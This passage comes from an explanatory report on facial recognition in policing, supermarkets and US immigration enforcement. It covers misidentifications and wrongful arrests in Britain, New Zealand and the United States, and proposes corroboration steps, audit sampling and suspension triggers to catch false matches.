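On 23 February 2024, when the threshold was still 0.6, police stopped Shaun Thompson near London Bridge. Thompson is a Black community worker who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of violence. The software had matched him with his brother, who was wanted by a court for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but instead of letting him walk on, they questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They ended the stop after he showed them a picture of his passport on his phone and they looked at his brother's police record.

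Thompson took the force to court with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The force agreed to pay him in a settlement over his own stop, so no court ruled on that part of the claim. On 21 April 2026 the High Court dismissed the rest of the claim, which challenged the policy the force had since adopted. According to the court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges found that the new rules on who may be on a watchlist, and on where and why police may use the cameras, were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, which the rules in the Bridges case were not.

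The court did not decide whether the policy was disproportionate or breached the public sector equality duty, because Thompson and Carlo did not argue either point. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. On the day of the ruling, Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that an appeal was planned.

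### New Zealand's supermarket trial

Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, ran live cameras in 25 stores from 8 February to 7 September 2024. Simpson Grierson's *Facing the future* explains that each store compared the faces of arriving customers with its own watchlist. Staff could list only people aged 18 or over who had behaved in a seriously harmful way. Two trained staff members had to confirm an alert before anyone acted on it.

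New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner monitored the supermarket trial of facial recognition and found that it complied with the country's Privacy Act. The cameras made 225,972,004 scans, including many repeat scans of the same customers, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*. Staff confirmed 1,208 of the 1,742 alerts as matches and did not confirm the other 534 (31%).

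During the trial, Foodstuffs raised the threshold for an alert from 90% to 92.5%. The Commissioner's office describes this percentage as the likelihood that the images match. If it were, at least nine in ten alerts should have been correct, but staff confirmed fewer than seven in ten. Some of the unconfirmed alerts may have been correct, but such a wide gap suggests that the percentage was a similarity score, not a probability. A shop assistant who took it for a probability would trust the alerts too much.

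#### How many customers staff misidentified

Sources differ on the number of misidentifications. Just after the trial, Foodstuffs reported one, plus four cases in which staff established a customer's identity only after speaking to them. RNZ's *Privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports that staff wrongly approached nine customers and asked two of them to leave. Foodstuffs North Island (2024) also gives a slightly higher number of alerts, 1,747.

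In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen uses the full inquiry report to count up to 13 failures of the two-person check. Staff either approached someone without two people confirming the match or found out afterwards that they had the wrong person. Sagen also counts 104 cases in which the stores' notes were too poor to rule out a failure, including 31 in which staff approached the customer but did not record whether the match was right.

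Even if all 117 cases were wrongful approaches, staff would have held back more than three-quarters of the false alerts, assuming that the unconfirmed alerts were false. This is much better than London's four out of 12. Supermarket staff had an advantage, because a customer who has just come in will usually be there for several minutes. Their false alerts may also have been easier to reject. In the experiments on reviewers, people caught more of the false matches that passed a loose threshold than of those that passed a strict one, and London's few errors had passed a strict one.

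The two-person rule did not make up for poor watchlist images, which contributed to one serious misidentification. According to Sagen, the inquiry said that Foodstuffs should have checked for such images before the trial began. The Commissioner also warned that developers had not trained the software on New Zealand's population, so it might make more errors with Māori and Pacific people. He expects Foodstuffs to monitor the effect of skin tone on accuracy and on how staff respond. The trial could not measure this, because stores did not record the ethnicity of the people they misidentified.

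The evaluator Foodstuffs North Island hired estimated that the cameras reduced serious harm, such as assaults, by 16% and prevented more than 100 incidents, according to the company's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024). The estimate is not very reliable because the stores without cameras, which were meant to serve as a comparison, stopped reporting regularly. The evaluator also thought the system most likely increased the chance of staff wrongly approaching someone.

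### Mobile Fortify

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people in the street. An agent points the phone at someone's face, and the app returns a name, a date of birth, a nationality and whether an immigration judge has ordered the person's deportation. The gallery contains 200 million images, according to user manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. The app draws on a wider set of government databases, which hold the 1.2 billion face images that Bloomberg News reported in February 2026, but it is not clear that every search covers all of them.

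A gallery of that size changes the odds. The best software in NIST's mugshot tests had an implied false match rate of about 1 in 530 million. If comparisons were independent, the chance that someone who is not in the gallery would get a false match at that rate would be:

| Gallery | Images | Chance of a false match |
|---|---|---|
| Average London watchlist | 15,537 | 0.003% |
| Custody images in a London phone pilot | 1 million | 0.2% |
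| Mobile Fortify, user manuals | 200 million | 31% |
| Mobile Fortify, all databases | 1.2 billion | 90% |

ICE may use a stricter threshold, which would lower these figures but cause more misses. However, a phone picture taken in the street is usually worse than a mugshot. People who should not be in the gallery at all are the most exposed to false matches. One of the two systems the app searches holds photographs of people entering the United States, according to emails quoted by Reason. A citizen who has never left the country may therefore have no true match there to outscore a stranger's photograph.

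The agent may not see the picture that produced the match. The app compares the face with every photograph the border agency holds of a person, but displays the one from that person's most recent encounter with the agency. A recent photograph is easier to compare with the person in front of the agent, but if an old, blurred picture caused a false match, the agent cannot see that it did.

According to 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*, people cannot refuse the scan, and a match counts as definitive even against a birth certificate. If agents follow that rule, a person cannot contest the result on the spot, and an agent who suspects a mistake has little basis for overriding it. Documents ended the stop of Shaun Thompson in London, but under this rule they would not outweigh the match.

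The Department of Homeland Security appears not to have published the number of wrong matches or an error rate for the app, so its record cannot be compared with the British and New Zealand ones. According to a coalition letter published by EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, ICE had not carried out a privacy impact assessment specifically for Mobile Fortify by November 2025, even though the government had said in a preliminary analysis that the app required one.

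In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced a six-month pilot of a phone app with which 100 officers may photograph suspects without their consent and search one million custody images, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026).

### The three uses compared

| | London live cameras | New Zealand supermarkets | Mobile Fortify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery | 13,419 to 19,199 entries | a separate list for each store | 200 million images or more |
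| Time to decide | seconds, before the person has walked past | minutes, while the customer shops | as long as agents hold the person |
| Power to refuse | officers may ignore an alert, but the policy expects them to approach | either of two staff can reject it | little, if a match is definitive |
| What the person can do | show documents | speak to staff, then complain to the company or the Commissioner | nothing on the spot, if a match is definitive |
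| Known errors | 10 of 2,077 alerts | up to 534 of 1,742 alerts, most of them stopped by staff | unpublished |

ICE agents have the most time to check a match but the least reason to use that time. A long stop improves the check only if the agent looks for evidence that could overturn the match and is allowed to act on it.

### Rare errors and the harm of a stop

Police forces argue that small watchlists and a human decision keep mistakes rare. Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, cites more than 2,100 arrests in total, and 12 false alerts from over three million faces scanned in 2025 (Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). Fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert (Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*). Sussex Police scanned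 180,000 faces and reported that all 61 alerts were correct.

These results are good largely because of the watchlists, and another force with other software may not get the same results. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the ICO, the data protection regulator, reports that Essex Police paused their live cameras after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

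Critics reply that a low error rate doesn't help the person whom police stop, who has to prove their innocence to an officer who already has a reason to doubt it. Thompson told the court that the stop left him angry, distressed and afraid that it would happen again. Some of the harm occurs without a false match. Carlo, who often attends protests, said that she does not wish to go to those where police use the cameras, and that she avoids the Notting Hill Carnival for fear of them. She had also seen police stop people for covering their faces near the cameras. The judges refused to admit the evidence about covered faces because it concerned how police use the policy, not whether the policy is lawful. In Minneapolis, the app may have correctly identified a woman who was observing ICE. She reported that an agent came up to her car and addressed her by name, according to McCray Jones of the American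 Civil Liberties Union's Wisconsin branch.

The two sides are counting different things. A false alert rate per face doesn't measure how long a wrong stop lasts or what officers demand during it, but a force could record both. It could also require officers who doubt a match to let the person go, unless the record suggests an immediate danger. Some wanted people would escape under this rule. Since London now has only about a dozen false alerts a year, the force could review each doubtful alert and find out how many wanted people escaped.

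## Confirming a match before acting on it

An investigator who receives a possible match from a retrospective search usually has days to check it against phone records, bank records and the suspect's own account of events. In several wrongful arrests in the United States, police skipped these checks or relied on another visual comparison of the same face.

### From a possible match to an arrest

A sound procedure would have six steps:

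1. The reviewer passes the candidate on as a lead, together with the probe and the rest of the candidate list, so that the investigator can see how many other people looked similar.
2. The investigator compares the candidate with everything else known about the offender, such as height, build, tattoos and vehicle.
3. The investigator looks for evidence that would connect the candidate with the crime or rule the candidate out, including evidence of being somewhere else.
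4. Before an arrest, the investigator writes down what evidence there is apart from the face and why it is enough. If there is none, there is no arrest.
5. Anyone who applies for a warrant tells the judge that the lead came from facial recognition and how clear the probe was.
6. If the case goes to court, the prosecutor discloses the search and the candidate list to the defence, since another face on the list may be the offender's.

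Existing rules cover parts of this. British police are supposed to treat a match as intelligence, and the New York Police Department (NYPD) says in its *Facial Recognition: Impact & Use Policy* (2026) that its searches are to be used with "human analysis and additional investigation". Since October 2024, Maryland law has barred police from arresting someone based on a match without independent supporting evidence. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that Francisco Arteaga, a robbery defendant, was entitled to details of the search that had led to him, including the software's error rates.

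Police can satisfy a rule against relying only on the software by adding any second piece of evidence, even one that would look much the same if the candidate were innocent. The word "solely" in European law has the same weakness.

### Evidence that does not depend on the face

Evidence is useful when it is much more likely to turn up if the candidate is the offender than if the candidate is only a lookalike. The rule for combining it with what is already known is

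odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the candidate is the offender ÷ chance of it if the candidate is a lookalike).

In the earlier example of 1,000 flagged pairs, a reviewer approved 67 true matches and 189 false ones, so about 26% of the leads were right. The table shows how that share changes when an investigator adds one more piece of evidence. The percentages in the middle columns are invented, but the contrast between the rows doesn't depend on their exact values.

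| Added evidence | Chance if the candidate is the offender | Chance if the candidate is a lookalike | Share of such leads that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 26% |
| An officer agrees that the faces match | 67% | 50% | 32% |
| A witness picks the candidate's photograph | 50% | 40% | 31% |
| The candidate's phone was near the scene | 80% | 1% | 97% |
| The candidate's phone was somewhere else | 20% | 99% | 7% |

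An officer's opinion of the faces adds little because the officer's errors overlap with the reviewer's. A phone record is far more informative, and it can clear a person as well as incriminate them.

Even a home address can be good evidence if the gallery is large. About 260,000 of the roughly 340 million people in the United States live in or around Fargo, North Dakota. If a gallery covered the whole country evenly, only about 1 in 1,300 false candidates for a crime in Fargo would live nearby. Investigators should look more closely at a candidate who does, and ask how one who lives a thousand miles away got to the scene. The check is much weaker when the gallery consists of people the local police have arrested, because most of them live nearby.

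#### Why a witness's choice adds so little

Detectives often put a candidate's photograph in a line-up with pictures of several other people and ask a witness to choose. This is not an independent check on the software's match, even though the witness was there and knows nothing about the software, because both rely on the candidate's resemblance to the offender. If the candidate is an innocent lookalike, the resemblance that caused the false match can also cause a false identification.

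Suppose instead that police had found the suspect through a number plate and that an innocent suspect had only a 5% chance of being picked from the line-up. The same witness's choice would then raise the share of correct leads from 26% to 78%, rather than to 31%. How much a line-up proves therefore depends on how police found the suspect.

The line-up can make a misidentification more likely. An officer chooses the other photographs to fit a general description, such as a bearded man in his thirties, but the software may have searched millions of faces for the one most like the offender's, so the suspect is likely to stand out. A witness who has seen only the security video provides even weaker confirmation, because they are repeating the reviewer's work with less training. Witnesses who have seen the suspect's photograph may also later recognise the defendant in court from the photograph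 rather than from the crime.

### The arrest of Trevis Williams

In February 2025 a woman in Manhattan reported that a delivery man had exposed himself to her. Police ran a grainy security camera still through facial recognition software, which returned several possible matches, all of them Black men with dreadlocks and facial hair. In April police arrested one of them, Trevis Williams of Brooklyn, charged him and held him for two days. Williams is 6 feet 2 inches tall, and he said afterwards that the man police wanted was 5 feet 6, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

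| Stage | What happened | What could have stopped the error |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A poor still produced several similar-looking men | Refusing to search with the still, or treating the whole list as doubtful |
| Description | The suspect was about eight inches shorter than Williams | Comparing the reported height with the one in his police record |
| Line-up | The woman picked his photograph and said she was confident | Requiring independent evidence before showing her the picture |
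| Interview | Williams denied that he was the man | Checking his phone's location and asking where he had been working |
| Prosecution | The defence offered evidence that he had been elsewhere | Dropping the case as soon as prosecutors had checked it |

Williams's lawyers said that location data put his phone about 12 miles away at the time. Diane Akerman of the Legal Aid Society, which represented him, told The Chief that prosecutors continued the case even after they received the alibi evidence. The case was dismissed, but Williams says he still thinks about what would have happened if he had been required to register as a sex offender.

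Height was the easiest of these checks, since the investigator could have noticed the eight-inch difference without leaving the office. A witness can easily misjudge height by two or three inches, but an error of eight is unusual.

The NYPD says it doesn't use facial recognition to establish probable cause, the legal ground for an arrest, and never arrests someone because of a match alone, according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD's use of facial recognition*. The Williams case is consistent with that statement because the police also had a witness. But the rule gives little protection when, as in that case, the second piece of evidence is a line-up built around the software's choice.

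### The Fargo case

In the spring of 2025, a woman used a false military identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. A facial recognition search using stills from the banks' cameras returned Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away, as a possible match. On 14 July, US marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after small children. She said she had never been to North Dakota.

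There were at least five occasions on which someone could have discovered the mistake:

1. A Fargo detective compared the stills with Lipps's driving licence and social media pictures and concluded that she matched in facial features, build and hair. This was a second opinion on the software's choice. It was not new evidence.
2. The detective had a suspect who lived several states away and several fraud dates to check. Travel, phone or bank records could have shown whether she had been in Fargo on any of them.
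3. According to Lipps, nobody from the Fargo police telephoned her before the arrest. A call might have alerted a real fraudster, but the police could have requested her records without telling her.
4. A judge approved the warrant. A required statement of the evidence apart from her appearance would have shown how little there was.
5. Lipps then spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, without bail, waiting for officers to take her to North Dakota. During that time nobody investigating the case tested her account.

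Her lawyer in Fargo did so by obtaining her bank records, which showed her making deposits and everyday purchases in Tennessee at the time of the frauds. Police interviewed her on 19 December, and on Christmas Eve prosecutors dropped the charges and the jail released her. She had been locked up for 163 days and says she lost her home, car and dog.

Dave Zibolski, Fargo's police chief at the time, acknowledged errors at a news conference in March 2026. The lead had come from police in neighbouring West Fargo, who had their own facial recognition software. Zibolski said senior officers in Fargo had not known about the software, and that the department would stop using its results and turn to state and federal intelligence centres instead. This may bring better searches, but they can still return a lookalike. Changing software also does not fix the failure that kept Lipps in jail, which was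 that nobody looked at her bank records.

The Jacksonville case combines features of the other two. After a man tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, in 2023, the software reported a 93% match with Robert Dillon, who lived about 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Two witnesses then picked Dillon from a photo line-up. Police treated their choices as confirmation and arrested him in August 2024, but prosecutors later dropped the case. The 93% was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the man. The witnesses' choices were not independent confirmation either, because the line-up included a lookalike found by the software.

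In January 2025 the Washington Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a face match without independent evidence connecting them to the crime.

### The New York watchdog's report

On 17 November 2026, New York City's Department of Investigation, whose inspector general oversees the NYPD, published a report on the force's facial recognition. According to The Chief, the report found that police largely comply with the city's law on disclosing surveillance technology, but it also found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The NYPD said it was reviewing the report.

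According to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), police had run about 26,000 searches, and about 8,700 of them, or one in three, had no recorded check by a supervisor. CaraComp sells face comparison software, so it is not a neutral source, and its figures don't show whether supervisors skipped the checks or failed to record them. Skipped checks would be worse for an innocent person under investigation, but an outsider trying to judge whether the control works can't tell which happened.

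Lack of staff is a poor excuse for the gap. If a check takes ten minutes, the 8,700 missing checks would take 1,450 hours, less than one person's working year. Doing all 26,000 would take a little over two full-time supervisors.

But a complete set of signatures would not have protected Trevis Williams unless the supervisors had asked what evidence the investigator had apart from the face. A supervisor who only compares the two faces again adds another opinion on the resemblance. Supervisors would be more useful if they refused to allow a line-up until the investigator had other evidence.

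Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys* reports that in 2022 the inspector general said the NYPD's published policy gave minimal information about oversight of the data. The inspector general's office could not audit the searches, partly because staff altered some of the submitted images before running them. Editing can make a poor image searchable, but it can also add details that the camera never recorded. Unless the file contains both the original and the edited image, nobody can tell whether the software matched the offender's face or the edits.

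The NYPD's 2023 policy allowed searches outside its own gallery only when one of three senior officials had approved the search for a stated reason. The Legal Aid Society (2025) complained that police had not always respected this limit. Outside searches are a problem because the gallery may be much larger, and so contain closer lookalikes. If another organisation runs the search, the NYPD's records may also not show it.

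Legal Aid says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years. Dividing that number by the many thousands of searches would give a misleadingly low rate, because Legal Aid sees only its own clients, and defendants who don't know about the search have no reason to report a false match. Some innocent people may also have pleaded guilty to minor charges to get out of jail.

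### The British inspection

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published its own findings the same month. In the title of its news release, it said that forces and the National Crime Agency "must improve oversight" of retrospective searches. The forces and the agency ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and about 215,600 (74%) returned a possible match to investigate.

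Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectors found some investigators who did not know that a match was only intelligence, and others who did not always do enough to corroborate a match before acting on it. Training could help the first group, but the second also needs time and a supervisor who will send back an inadequate file.

Police also don't always log their use of the software, according to CaraComp, so someone can become a suspect with no record of why. A supervisor cannot question a search that is not in the file, and a prosecutor cannot disclose it. The defence will then probably assume the case began with the witness's choice or the officer's recognition, and give that evidence more weight than it deserves.

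In August 2026 the ICO, the data protection regulator, reported mixed results from its audits of a sample of police forces. It called for clear senior oversight of staff who use facial recognition, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*.

#### Disagreement over the findings

Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said police were committed to using the searches responsibly and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's potential. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch thought treating matches as evidence significantly increased the risk of people being arrested for crimes in towns they had never visited. Pete Fussey pointed out that the law already requires meaningful human scrutiny. The report, however, gave examples of investigators who accepted the computer's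 suggestion without question.

The inspectors found only a small number of cases of inappropriate action. This is somewhat reassuring, but the logs were incomplete, so they could not have found every case. Kathryn Stone, the inspector responsible, called for a clearer legal framework and stronger national standards. According to the report, no comprehensive statute governs the technology, which makes it harder for forces to know what safeguards they must provide.

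A police force can also mistake an officer's opinion for an independent check. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that when Alvi Choudhury complained about his wrongful arrest, Thames Valley Police conceded that it "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force still concluded that it had not racially profiled him, because officers had assessed the images themselves before the arrest. If the software was more likely to return a wrong face for someone of Choudhury's ethnicity, the officers' agreement could not remove that bias, because it had already affected which face they were shown.

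### The benefits and the cost of checking

Police forces value retrospective searches mainly for their speed. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study which found that an identification typically took minutes with facial recognition and around 14 days without it. South Wales officers used the technology on footage from a bus and other cameras to identify Craig Walters, who had followed a woman off the bus and attacked her. They arrested him within 48 hours, and a court jailed him for life in 2021. Forces also use the searches to identify missing people and the dead. New York police say facial recognition has helped close several prominent violent cases. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits the technology with helping catch thousands of dangerous criminals a year.

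These benefits are real, and in a case like Walters's a two-week delay could have put other women in danger. But the forces selected these successes as examples, and the South Wales figure measures how quickly police got a name, not how often the name was right. The time saved is also a good argument for corroboration, because a force that gets a name 14 days sooner can spend an afternoon checking phone and bank records and still save almost two weeks.

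The total workload is harder to dismiss. If investigators spent two hours on each of the 215,600 British searches that returned a possible match, the work would take about 431,000 hours a year. That is 216 full-time investigators, or about five for each of the more than 40 forces. The true figure should be lower because operators reject some candidates before an investigator sees them, but it will rise as forces search more often and as larger galleries return more strangers who resemble the person sought. A force with too few investigators to check its matches can raise its threshold or stop searching for minor offences. Acting on unchecked leads instead would harm the people it wrongly arrests.

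Some critics would reject all of these arrangements. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, has long argued that police facial recognition is too dangerous whether or not it is accurate, a position restated in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025). Corroboration does not answer this objection, because it protects people from a wrong match but does nothing for a protester whom the software identifies correctly.

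### Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams

The most detailed corroboration rules in the United States resulted from a wrongful arrest in Detroit. In 2018 a man stole watches from a Detroit shop. Police ran a still from the shop's video through facial recognition software, which matched it with an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. A detective then showed a set of photographs to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person, and the contractor picked Williams. In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

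Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to accept new rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face match, or because of a match followed directly by a line-up.
- They may not put a candidate in a line-up unless independent and reliable evidence already links that person to the crime.
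- Officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The line-up rule is the most valuable of these because it requires an investigator to find evidence of another kind before the witness sees the photograph, when a false match is still easy to abandon. It would have blocked the line-ups in New York and Jacksonville that led to the arrests of Trevis Williams and Robert Dillon. There was no such line-up in Fargo, and the outcome there would have depended on whether a supervisor counted the detective's own comparison as independent evidence.

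Detroit's earlier experience suggests that adding another reviewer was not enough. From September 2019, the city's policy limited searches to serious crimes and required a second examiner and a supervisor to approve each lead. In February 2023, Detroit police still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, after a face match and after a victim picked her from a line-up. Nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. The department announced tighter limits on line-ups that August, and the settlement made such limits enforceable in court.

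It is still uncertain whether the new rules have reduced wrongful arrests. Three are publicly known from between July 2019 and February 2023, or about 0.8 a year. At that rate, there would be about a 20% chance of seeing none in two years, so two years without a known case would be only weak evidence that the rules work. A better measure would be how many leads detectives drop for lack of independent evidence, and how many of the people those leads identified later turn out to be innocent or guilty. Detroit could collect these figures from its case files if detectives record dropped leads as carefully as the ones that end in an arrest.

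## Auditing by sample when not every case can be checked

Detroit could use its case files to learn how well the new rules work, but few agencies have the staff to reinvestigate every search. In Britain, corroborating every possible match could take investigators about 431,000 hours a year. An auditor who reinvestigates a random sample can estimate, in a small fraction of that time, how often the whole process goes wrong. Managers can then raise the threshold, replace weak reviewers or stop a type of search. These changes improve the system, but most cases remain unexamined.

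### How many cases to check

Suppose an agency promises that at most 1 in 1,000 of the matches it confirms is wrong. An auditor draws n confirmed matches at random, investigates each one and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of such a clean sample would be

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−n × p).

If a fraction p of all cases contain errors, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains none falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. An auditor who finds no errors in n sampled cases can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n. To show with that confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the auditor needs a sample of about 3,000 cases with no errors.

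| Limit on the error rate | Clean cases needed | Hours, at two hours a case | Hours for six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 600 | 3,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 36,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 360,000 |

The number of cases an audit needs to sample does not depend on the size of the gallery or the number of searches. Britain's 215,600 possible matches a year would need a sample of 3,000, the same as a system with ten times as many. Checking the sample would occupy about three people for a year.

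If the sample contains one error, the upper limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, so 3,000 cases show only that the rate is below about 1 in 630. The agency should fix the sample size and the permitted number of errors beforehand, because an auditor who keeps adding cases until the result looks acceptable will pass too many bad systems. The test is also hard to pass, since a system with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error.

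Each demographic group needs its own sample. If a group accounts for 5% of confirmed matches, a random sample of 3,000 will include about 150 from that group, and finding no errors in those 150 shows only that the group's error rate is below 2%. Even if 1% of the group's matches were wrong, ten times the limit, the auditor would find no errors among the 150 about 22% of the time. Checking 3,000 cases for each of the six groups in the National Physical Laboratory's tests would take 18,000 cases.

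The formula also assumes that the cases are chosen at random and are independent of each other. Someone other than the reviewers should draw the sample, after the reviewers have made their decisions. Fifty searches for the same man provide much less evidence than fifty searches for different people, because they are not independent.

### Hidden test pairs

Reinvestigating old cases is slow because the auditor has to establish who was in the picture. An agency can measure its reviewers' accuracy faster by slipping pairs of photos with known answers into their ordinary work. Airport security software similarly inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage.

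The agency can test reviewers of face searches with true pairs from solved cases and false pairs from the searches it runs with volunteers' pictures to check its threshold. Reviewers should know that tests take place but not which pairs are tests. The software must remove each test pair before it reaches an investigator, or someone in the gallery could become a suspect in an invented crime.

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each pair checks about 48 pairs in an eight-hour day. If one pair in 20 is a test, the reviewer judges 100 test pairs in about 42 working days. Suppose all 100 are false matches and the reviewer accepts 21. The reviewer's true rate of accepting false matches then probably lies between about 14% and 30%. This is precise enough to identify someone who accepts half of the false matches, but not to rank two good reviewers. Pooling the results of ten reviewers would estimate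 the team's rate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

The tests take up 5% of the reviewers' time. They may keep reviewers alert when real mismatches are rare, but a test with many more mismatches than usual may make reviewers look better than they are.

The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics*, from the professional body for police in England and Wales, describes a similar test for live cameras. A force "seeds" a test watchlist with people such as officers or staff, who then walk past the cameras. The share of their passes that sets off an alert shows what share of wanted people the system would find. The College warns forces not to focus too closely on raising this share, because that may also increase false alerts. Seeding tests the cameras and software, but to test the officers as well, a force would have to stage false alerts with volunteers who had agreed to be stopped.

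### Logs that include rejected candidates

If a file contains only the accepted match, an auditor cannot tell how many faces the reviewer rejected or whether one of them was the right person. A usable log would contain the original probe image and any edited version, the software version and threshold, the whole candidate list, the reviewer's verdict on each face and the time taken. Investigators should later add what they learned about the person's identity.

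Essex Police (2026) require live camera operators to log every alert and officers to report the outcome of each stop. But the force's procedure also calls for deleting the personal data behind an alert within 24 hours. This protects privacy, but it means an auditor who arrives a week later can read the recorded decision without being able to compare the faces. The procedure does allow the force to keep data for evaluation if it documents this, so it could keep the data from a random sample of alerts for a few weeks under tight access rules.

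How the log classifies alerts also matters. In the College of Policing's *Terminology*, a "false alert" is one that the operator rejects from the pictures alone, and a "confirmed false alert" is one where officers stop the person and find that it is someone else. An alert that looks right but that nobody follows up should count as unresolved. Big Brother Watch observers at early deployments in London saw people set off alerts and walk on without being stopped, and the police sometimes recorded these matches as true.

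### Deciding in advance when to stop

An audit has little effect if managers can explain away every bad result. The agency should decide beforehand which results require suspending the system, who can order the suspension, and what must happen before the system restarts. The triggers could include reviewers accepting too many hidden false pairs, one group's error rate exceeding the limit, or a wrongful arrest.

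A limit can be too loose to serve as a trigger. Essex Police permit one false alert per 1,000 faces, in line with national guidance. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the force had scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments and recorded four false alerts. The limit would have allowed about 2,586, so the software could have produced several hundred times as many false alerts without breaching it.

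After three false alerts within a short period, but before any breach, the force traced the alerts to poor watchlist pictures and set the software to reject small images. This was sensible, but it depended on managers choosing to investigate.

A trigger closer to normal performance would be more useful. Four errors in 2.6 million faces is about one per 650,000, or roughly one every three months at the pace of the force's first year. The force could, for example, suspend its cameras whenever a block of 650,000 faces produced four or more false alerts. If false alerts occurred independently and the error rate had not changed, this would happen in about 2% of blocks. If the error rate had risen fivefold, a single block would trigger a suspension 73% of the time, and if it had risen tenfold, 99% of the time.

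### What a sample misses

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of Britain's possible matches led police to accuse the wrong person. That would affect about 216 people a year, and an audit of 3,000 cases would find about three of them. The audit would not help the rest, even if it led to better software the following year. Sampling therefore cannot replace corroboration before an arrest. People outside the sample also need to know that a face match led the police to them, so that they can challenge the match.

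Some errors go undetected even in the sampled cases. If a reviewer rejects the right suspect and the police never solve the crime, nobody learns of the mistake. The same may happen if an innocent person pleads guilty. A likeness that fooled the reviewer can also fool an auditor who only compares the same two photographs again. Hidden pairs and seeded watchlists avoid this problem because the tester knows the answer, but they measure performance only on test cases. For real cases that nobody can settle, an honest auditor reports a range, calculated by counting them all as correct and then all as wrong.

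### The Information Commissioner's audits

The most extensive outside audits of British police facial recognition come from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. It published the first, of South Wales Police and Gwent Police, in August 2025. Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* reports that the audit covered staff training, data retention and impact assessments and did not focus on the technology. The regulator was satisfied that trained staff oversaw the system and that no decisions were solely automated. This shows that people checked the matches, but not how many wrong ones they caught. The ICO (2025) said that the result did not amount to approval for other forces.

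Later audits gave Essex Police a "reasonable" level of assurance for live facial recognition and a "high" one for retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Leicestershire Police got "reasonable" for retrospective searches, with a recommendation to document their use of the Police National Database. These ratings concern compliance with data protection law, so a force could earn the highest one without knowing how often its reviewers accept a false match.

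Local Government Lawyer reports that by August 2026 the regulator had made 107 recommendations to five police forces, which accepted all of them at least in part. The weak areas included senior oversight, training, records of where images came from, and checks for accuracy and bias. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that compliance was better for live cameras than for retrospective searches. This is worrying because retrospective searches use much larger galleries, and bystanders cannot see them happening.

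An audit of the Metropolitan Police followed in November 2026, but it did not assess the phone app the force was already piloting. Big Brother Watch (2026) calls the app's scans intrusive. An audit can quickly become incomplete when a force adds a new kind of search.

#### The bias nobody reported

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) learned of the bias in the Police National Database software more than a year after police chiefs did, and about a week before it issued its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Emily Keaney, its deputy commissioner, called this disappointing because the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police. The ICO had published its first audit after police chiefs learned of the bias but before it learned of the bias itself.

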